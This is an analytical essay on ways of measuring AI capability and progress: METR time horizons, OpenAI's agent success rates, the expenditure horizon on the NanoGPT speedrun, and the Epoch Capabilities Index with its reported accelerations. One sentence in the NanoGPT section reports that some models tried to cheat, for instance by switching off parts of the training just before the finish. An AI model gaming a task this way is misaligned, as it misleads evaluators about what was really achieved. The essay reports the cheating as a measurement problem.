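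With differences this large, the average success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. If researchers give their agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-software assignments, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the assignments, the rate rises to 63%. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers may also give a better model harder assignments because they trust it more, in which case its success rate will understate the improvement.

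The figures also leave out most of the work that researchers still do themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of AI research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning was still rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

METR's formula can roughly convert OpenAI's numbers into time horizons. The table uses each group's geometric midpoint as the assumed length of a typical task, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

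| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents' 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the leading horizons on METR's tasks. Their 80% horizon hardly grew, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. But the 80% horizon is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. Rounding in the four percentages could account for nearly all of its growth, so we can't tell from these figures alone how fast it is rising.

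### Naam's criticism

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI models can do in real research. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. He compares these with METR's 80% horizons, which he extrapolates to newer models using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours, 33 times his figure for OpenAI, and six hours, 41 times his figure for Google.

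His evidence covers only two companies. He complains that Anthropic has published much less and redacted the most compelling evidence from METR's study of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A large part of the gap probably comes from the unit. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and METR's own measured range is 5 to 18 times. If the companies' estimates assume experts who know the material, adjusting for METR's range leaves a gap of 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold at OpenAI and 2.3-fold to 8.2-fold at Google. The extrapolation may explain some of the rest. Naam reads the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart as four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. This comparison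 probably understates the gap, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, and those would probably have longer horizons on METR's tasks too.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to faulty assignments. If 10% of assignments are impossible because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the October slope from the table, this reduces its 80% horizon to about a third of what it would otherwise be. If 20% of assignments were impossible, every agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. Naam allows for such assignments in his figure for OpenAI, and says that the uncertainty about them doesn't change his overall conclusions much. METR can deal with this problem more easily, because it can repair or remove faulty tasks.

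The strongest reply to Naam is that METR's trend can hold even if benchmark hours don't equal working hours. Kwa has long warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, and that the slope of the trend matters more than any model's exact value. If horizons on real work were shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor of 33, they would reach any given length about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

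This reply works only if the factor is constant, and Naam argues that it is growing. He accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In the table above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months and its 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold. The gap therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 3 for the 80% horizon.

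A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, particularly when researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports. Naam makes a good case against treating benchmark hours as hours of a company's work. His claim that the gap between the two is growing is plausible but much less certain.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. This result does not show how close the models came, for the same reason that METR's count of useful evaluation designs does not.

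Agents can also be useful despite low success rates. In a small survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. They work for the company that makes the model, so their answers deserve somewhat less weight. Still, an agent that fails most long assignments when left alone can save a researcher time if the researcher notices the failures early.

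### What a horizon of several months could mean

On Kwa and colleagues' original trend, the horizon would reach one month (167 working hours) in about 2030. If it instead starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in the spring of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the spring of 2028. Kwa calls speculation about horizons this long fraught, because nobody has precisely defined what kind of tasks METR's suite represents, and different reasonable choices of long tasks could produce quite different trends.

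Collaboration makes even the length of such a task ambiguous. If four engineers finish a project in three months, it has taken a year of labour. One person working alone might need less than a year, with no meetings to attend, or much longer, having to learn three colleagues' specialties. Kwa describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, which best matches the lone engineer's time, but a company can't observe that time if it always uses a team. Counting the project as 12 months rather than three adds two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current pace.

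The amount of help given during a task matters as much as the task's length. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI model could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project with no feedback. He thought there was no right answer because METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with people.

A model with a 50% horizon of one week has an 18% chance of finishing a 12-week project alone, according to METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. If the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, as Ord once proposed, its chance of finishing would be about 0.02%. A supervisor could check the work at the end of each week and have the model repeat any week that went wrong. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the model will finish eventually, after an average of 24 attempts.

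That example assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the supervisor can recognise a failure. Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result, so the model may never get past one difficult week of work. Checking a week of research may also take a lot of the supervisor's time. Kwa similarly argues that a longer horizon may halve the number of times a person has to step in when work is automated, but the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, so each may take more human work to fix.

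Measuring a months-long horizon would therefore require a stated rule about feedback. Evaluators could give the model and the human testers the same number of meetings with a manager and count the manager's time as part of the cost. Without such a rule, two laboratories could correctly report very different horizons for the same model.

### Measuring progress in dollars

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't require ever longer tasks. This measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and AI models produce the same improvement. AI models often make cheap, easy improvements more efficiently than people do, but fall behind as the budget grows.

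METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. The contest has no maximum score because any faster method counts as an improvement, although each further gain may be harder to find.

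According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and it can't have held for the whole contest. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would have cost nearly $900,000 at that price. METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000, so early gains were probably much cheaper.

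Six AI models then worked on the contest's 78th record, from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's price estimate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

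The $3,300 horizon must be Opus 4.8's, because people would have gained 1.3% for that money, more than GPT-5.5 gained in total. This result depends heavily on the cost of human labour. If a 1% gain cost people $5,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would rise to about $7,000 without any change in the model. Making the model cheaper to run would also lengthen the horizon. That is appropriate for a measure of economic value, but a longer horizon isn't necessarily evidence of greater ability.

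The measure has a floor but no ceiling. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both have a horizon of zero, so it can't distinguish between them. The starting record had already been optimised 78 times by people, which leaves few easy gains for weaker models. METR could add an earlier starting point for them, but a 1% gain would then take a different amount of effort. Some models also tried to cheat, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. A single contest also can't show how well models improve other software. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, but considered most of them routine adjustments.

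METR did not test the newest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and it tested all models working alone. People who use AI selectively might achieve more per dollar than either people or AI alone, although METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. METR says an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

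## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) defines its unit by two AI models, whereas METR's scales use hours of human work or the cost of that work. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Epoch AI places all other models on the scale using scores from dozens of benchmarks.

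Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to track AI progress over many years, which no single benchmark allows because most saturate within months or a few years.

### A curve for each benchmark

The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single item, so the slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard, but quickly if they are about equally hard and models have reached that level.

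Total scores are available for many benchmarks whose developers never published the answers to individual questions. But the fit ignores how many questions each total is based on. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with fewer than four scores. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, which often used different harnesses. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the estimates. They fixed the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns,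 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. One unit equals about 24 points on the published index.

### What the Bayesian version changed

The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also rescales benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. If it has tested a model at several settings, it uses only the best score on each benchmark.

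The fitting method has also changed from the 2025 version, which gave one best value for each capability and difficulty. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a distribution of plausible values. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's distribution with a 90% interval. Its *ECI frontier trend* gives o3 a score of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and the other intervals describe positions relative to those two.

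The new version also treats scores near the ends differently. Least squares gives a miss of three percentage points the same weight everywhere. The Bayesian version expects less scatter near 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If scores scatter by 10 points around 50%, they scatter by 2.8 points around 2%. A three-point miss is then trivial in the middle of the scale but noticeable at the floor. This is more realistic, but it gives more influence to scores near the ends, where faulty questions and lucky guesses matter most.

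The distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. A model that solves none of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 might still solve up to 7% of similar problems, at the 95% confidence level. But the fit uses 0.1% for any score of zero, regardless of how many problems the model attempted.

### Two models with no benchmark in common

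Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 40%, while a new model has taken only a hard one and scored 70%. A third model, from the years between, scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that both benchmarks have a known slope of 0.1 per index point. Solving the formula for the distance between a model and a benchmark gives:

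C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The third model is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and the old model is 4.1 points below it, so the third model is 17.9 points ahead of the old one. The new model is 8.5 points above the hard benchmark's difficulty and the third model is 8.5 points below it, so the new model is 16.9 points ahead of the third. The new model is therefore 34.9 points ahead of the old one, although the two have never answered the same question. If the third model has an index of 130, the old one has about 112 and the new one about 147.

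This works because the third model passed some tasks and failed others on both benchmarks. In the next table, the slopes are the same, but the third model's scores are closer to the ceiling of the easy benchmark and the floor of the hard one.

| Third model on the easy benchmark | Third model on the hard benchmark | Distance between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 22 points |
| 90% | 10% | 44 points |
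| 98% | 2% | 78 points |
| 99% | 1% | 92 points |
| 100%, recorded as 99.9% | 0%, recorded as 0.1% | 138 points |

Near 0% and 100%, a change of one percentage point on each benchmark changes the distance by 14 points, which is most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the last row, the distance depends entirely on the choice to record 0% as 0.1% and 100% as 99.9%. Recording them as 0.01% and 99.99% would make the distance 184 points.

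Real links can be nearly as lopsided. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier fit, five models have scores on both GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4's 1% on OTIS Mock AIME could have been anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding. With a slope of about 0.22, estimated from the two anchor models' scores, that rounding range alone spans five index points.

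The full index is better connected than this pair of benchmarks. GPT-4 also took tests of intermediate difficulty, which connect the arithmetic to the competition problems in smaller steps. Each step adds some error, as in a chain of school grades, but the index has several routes between the same two benchmarks, and these can be checked against each other.

### Is the index saturation-proof?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "Saturation-proof" because models remain comparable when individual benchmarks saturate. The scale has no maximum, and the claim is true as long as some other benchmark still separates the models. For example, two strong models may both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande while their FrontierMath scores differ widely.

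The index can't distinguish models that are near the ceiling of every benchmark they were tested on. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the index's formula to show that the range of ability a benchmark covers depends on its slope. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current index, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Models at 170 and 180 on the index should score 99.4% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-1, but 88% and 94% on WeirdML, so WeirdML can still separate them, though not very precisely.

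Epoch AI gives a model an index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would therefore get no index, which is better than an arbitrary high number. Epoch AI also excludes models released before 2023 because their data are too sparse, which creates a similar gap at the low end.

The index therefore avoids saturation only while developers keep producing benchmarks hard enough for the best models, and enough models are tested on both the new benchmarks and the old ones. Combining benchmarks can't supply information that none of them contains.

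### When a new benchmark looks too hard

Ho and colleagues say that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, its difficulty can't be low, or some models would have done well. But the difficulty could be almost any high number, because models score near zero whether the benchmark is just out of reach or far out of reach. The estimate therefore has more room to be too high than too low.

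The slope adds to the problem. Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 140 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. A shallow curve with a distant midpoint fits this score as well as a steep curve with a nearer midpoint, but the two curves give different capability estimates for a later model that scores higher.

| Assumed slope | Implied difficulty | Capability if a later model scores 10% | If it scores 50% | If it scores 90% |
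|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 179 | 157 | 179 | 201 |
| 0.2 | 159 | 148 | 159 | 170 |

If the true slope is 0.2 but the fit uses 0.1, the first model to solve half the tasks appears to be at 179 instead of 159. In the Bayesian version, the estimated slope of such a benchmark comes largely from the typical slope of other benchmarks, because its own scores provide so little information about it.

The later model's other results can correct the error. If several benchmarks with intermediate scores put its ability at 155, the program can fit its 50% on the new benchmark by lowering that benchmark's difficulty to 155 and making the curve steeper. The correction is weakest for the most capable models, because they score near the maximum on most older benchmarks and so have few other informative scores. The new benchmark's exact difficulty hardly affects the estimates for models that score zero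 on it. An overestimate of the difficulty therefore tends to exaggerate the lead of the best models over the rest.

As more models do well on the benchmark, the estimate of its difficulty should fall, and the first successful model's index may fall with it. Epoch AI warns that a model's index can shift slightly even when its own data haven't changed. GPT-5's index can't shift, because Epoch AI fixes it at 150. If new data showed that GPT-5's capability had been overestimated, the other models' scores would change instead.

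Faulty questions can also make a benchmark look too hard. In Epoch AI's earlier data, GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1%. With those models at 150 and 130 on the index, fitting a curve to the two scores gives a difficulty of about 156. Epoch AI later found that 43% of the questions were faulty. If no model can pass a faulty question, GPT-5's 25% becomes 44% of the attainable score, and the difficulty falls to about 151. The index now corrects for this, but only on benchmarks whose error rate someone has measured.

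### What the checks can detect

Ho and colleagues tested several of their assumptions. Their estimates changed very little when they used a different benchmark to fix the zero and unit, or when they changed the minimum number of scores per model. The average rate of progress hardly changed when they randomly dropped benchmarks.

They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two fitted about equally well (R² was 0.864 for the S-shaped curve and 0.868 for the line), and both were typically off by 10 percentage points. The similar fit is reassuring about the middle of the scale, where the two nearly coincide, but it also means these data aren't enough to tell which is better at the ends. There, a step from 98% to 99% is a large gain in capability under the S-shaped curve but a small one under the straight line.

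*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the intervals of the index depend on modelling assumptions, as those of IQ scores do. This is Lord's argument applied to benchmarks. Epoch AI says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That follows only if the same type of curve fits chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks, and there is no strong reason to expect that it does. If the curves changed shape gradually as benchmarks got harder, the distances between models at the top of the index would change, but the order of the models could stay the same.

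To look for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests, Ho and colleagues also compared nine benchmarks that large AI companies had reported with ten that they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three index points. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Reporting is also only a rough indicator of tuning, since a company can tune a model to a benchmark without reporting its score.

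### From index points to hours

A capability of 2.65 means little on its own, so Ho and colleagues looked for a link to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The fitted relationship is:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for most of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high R² can easily arise by chance.

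The table applies the formula to some of the capabilities in the paper and compares the results with METR's measurements.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR, TH1 | METR, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

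The formula's result for GPT-5 lies between METR's two measurements, so its error is no larger than the effect of changing the task suite. For the two Claude models, the formula gives much shorter horizons than METR measured, probably because METR's tasks are mostly software work and Claude models tend to be better at programming than their overall index indicates.

Extending the line to future models is much riskier. An error of 0.1 in C, or two to three index points, changes the horizon by about 45% anywhere on the scale. If the true slope above GPT-5 were 10% lower, the horizon at a capability of 4.4 would be about half as long. No model in the data had a horizon of more than a few hours, so the slope beyond that is untested. Overestimating benchmark difficulty could also inflate C for the leading models, and the formula would then give them much longer horizons.

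Ho and colleagues extend the formula to a capability of about 4.4, which they project for October 2028, and report a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 and 2,800 at 4.5. Their figure seems to correspond to 4.5 and to weeks of 168 hours, counting nights and weekends. METR measures horizons in working time, and 2,800 hours is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

The formula also implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 index points, close to the five-point rule that Naam used to extrapolate horizons. That rule is now harder to test because Epoch AI has added METR's time horizons to the index. A match between the two measures is therefore partly built in, especially for a new model with few other scores.

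### Whether one number is enough

If a single scale measures ability and scores on every benchmark rise with it, a model that is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them, apart from noise. Real models often don't fit this pattern. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and LLaMA-33B both have an index of about 109, but Qwen scored 76% on GSM8K and LLaMA scored 44%. At their high reasoning settings, o3 and GPT-5 mini both have an index of about 144, but GPT-5 mini scored 20% on FrontierMath and o3 scored 10%.

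Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation among models. The first was roughly the general capability that the index measures. The second, which he called "Claudiness", separated models that are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

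Comparing models with people makes the problem worse. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ability can produce both results. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a version of the index that has four abilities per test-taker and includes human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This is a form of multidimensional IRT, which psychometricians use for tests that draw on several skills.

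The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, but experts still led in fluid intelligence. The four-ability model also predicted left-out scores far better than a single-ability version. Part of that improvement probably comes from the human groups, whose results a single ability fits especially badly, so the improvement is weaker evidence about comparisons among AI models.

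The extra abilities are hard to estimate reliably. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and the statistical model had to estimate four abilities from them. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that newer releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted by years some forecasts of when models would overtake them.

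The assumption about newer releases is partly circular, like the slowing growth that the Iowa test developers built into their scale. The four-ability model raises its estimates for newer releases only slightly, and strong data can override this. But when a new model has few scores, part of its apparent improvement comes from the assumption. This is clearest for the ability based on older tests. Nobody had run the tests that define it on the leading models, and the researchers left it out of their forecasts.

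These problems are a good argument for a single number. Ho and colleagues chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would give useful results, not because they believe capability is really one-dimensional. It predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Four or more informative scores can support one estimate per AI model, but estimates of several abilities depend heavily on added assumptions.

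A single number is most useful for comparing models that are far apart. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would show under almost any weighting of the benchmarks. When two companies' models are three points apart, the mix of programming, mathematics and image tests can decide which is ahead. Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each requiring at least two benchmarks in its field. A buyer who needs a programming assistant is better served by the software index, even if its margin of error is wider.

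### Setting difficulty from the task itself

The index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, so it works poorly for benchmarks that nearly all models fail. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead measured difficulty with rubrics they wrote for 18 kinds of demand, such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge a task requires. A language model used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, on levels from 0 to 5 or higher. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

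Like METR's human times, these ratings exist before any model attempts the task, so a benchmark can have a difficulty even if every model scores zero on it. Models that took different tests can be compared without a third model to link them, as long as the ratings mean the same thing on both tests. Adding a new model doesn't change the positions of the old ones. Because there are 18 scales, a low score can be traced to a particular demand, which isn't possible with a low index.

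The ratings still don't remove the ceiling, since the ability of a model that passes nearly every task at the highest rated level could be anywhere above that level. At the floor, a rating can show that a task requires a lot of reasoning, but not how much better a model must become to succeed.

The ratings are also hardest to check for difficult tasks. A rater that can't solve a research problem may not recognise what the solution requires. Something that makes a task harder for people may make it easier for a model, as METR found when it scrambled the file names in its document search. The levels come from the wording of a rubric, so the step from level 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

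The two methods could correct each other. Epoch AI could first estimate a new benchmark's difficulty from its rated demands, then give the models' scores more weight as they rise above the floor. It could test this on benchmarks that are now well understood by estimating their difficulty from only the ratings and the earliest scores. If the ratings brought these early estimates closer to the later ones, they would reduce the overestimate where correction is most needed.

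## Measuring an acceleration on a joined scale

To find out whether AI progress has sped up, researchers need a scale that covers several years of models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or another joined scale. Using such scales, one group reported an acceleration across the industry in 2024, and another reported an acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025. Both claims compare distances at the top of a scale with distances lower down, so they depend on the interval property.

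### Two reported accelerations

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the first acceleration to April 2024, when the best index score began rising 90% faster. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same result with the 2025 version of the index. The best score rose by 0.352 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards (about 8 and 16 points on the published scale), a 1.95-fold acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the acceleration fell to about 1.7-fold and the break moved to mid-2024.

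A program that looks for a bend in noisy data will often find one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a stricter method. It fits several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For all three, two separate straight lines predicted the left-out data best. But these measures cover overlapping models and skills, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

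The second claim comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

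Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained its own figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models.

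The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart with one year of data. If a company normally gains 12 points a year, a one-time jump of 11 points brings that year's gain to 23, about 1.9 times the usual amount. The next year it would gain 12 points if the pace had stayed the same, but 23 if the pace had changed. The unreleased models matter because they extend the record beyond the jump.

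Outsiders can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. thezvi writes that the full report ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

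Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Until more evidence is public, the index result is the main part of the argument that outsiders can examine.

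### Why a change of speed needs equal units

Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 100, 110, 120 and 140. The score rises by 10 points in each of the first two intervals and by 20 in the last, so progress seems to double in speed. If we relabel the scale so that every two points above 120 become one, the top score becomes 130 and the best score rises by 10 points every year.

This relabelling needn't change any prediction. For example, a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 on the old scale has a difficulty of 130 on the new one, and its curve is twice as steep above 120.

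| Year | Old label | New label | Expected benchmark score on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 5% |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 12% |
| 4 | 140 | 130 | 50% |

Both scales put the models in the same order, but progress accelerates on one and is steady on the other. This is Lord's relabelling argument applied to the pace of progress. Bond and Lang could make a gap between groups of pupils grow or shrink for the same reason.

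### What holds the units in place

Epoch AI can reply that the relabelled curve in this example is no longer logistic, because it has a kink at 120. If every benchmark must follow a logistic curve, the analyst can only add a constant to all scores or multiply them all by a constant, and neither change affects a comparison of speeds. A fixed curve shape therefore gives "twice as fast" a definite meaning, though "twice as capable" still depends on where the analyst puts zero.

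The reply works best where benchmarks cover a wide range, because the kink shows up only on benchmarks that give informative scores on both sides of 120. If a benchmark is informative only well above 120, doubling its slope leaves the useful part of its curve logistic, so the data fit the relabelled scale just as well. At the top of the index, the older benchmarks are close to saturation and the newest have few high scores, so few benchmarks can reveal a stretched scale there.

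The top scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 16 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress. Overestimating the difficulty of new benchmarks can also add to the apparent acceleration.

Another defence uses METR's time horizons. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon, equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of human working time. Ho and colleagues found that the two are strongly correlated, but a curved relationship can also produce a strong correlation. For example, the R² between the accelerating series 100, 110, 120 and 140 and the steady series 100, 110, 120 and 130 is 0.97.

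Comparing the accelerations themselves is more informative. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, the change in the index in April 2024 implies that the time horizon's doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. They cite a fall from seven months to four in METR's data, a 1.75-fold acceleration. Epoch AI puts the acceleration in METR's horizons at only 40% and dates it to October 2024. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but if they were linearly related, they should also show the same amount of acceleration.

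Mythos Preview allows a rough test of the same relationship nearer the top. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump in index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the correlation with Anthropic's index and expected a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and six hours at 80%. METR later reported an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes Todd's 40 hours but not the 87 hours.

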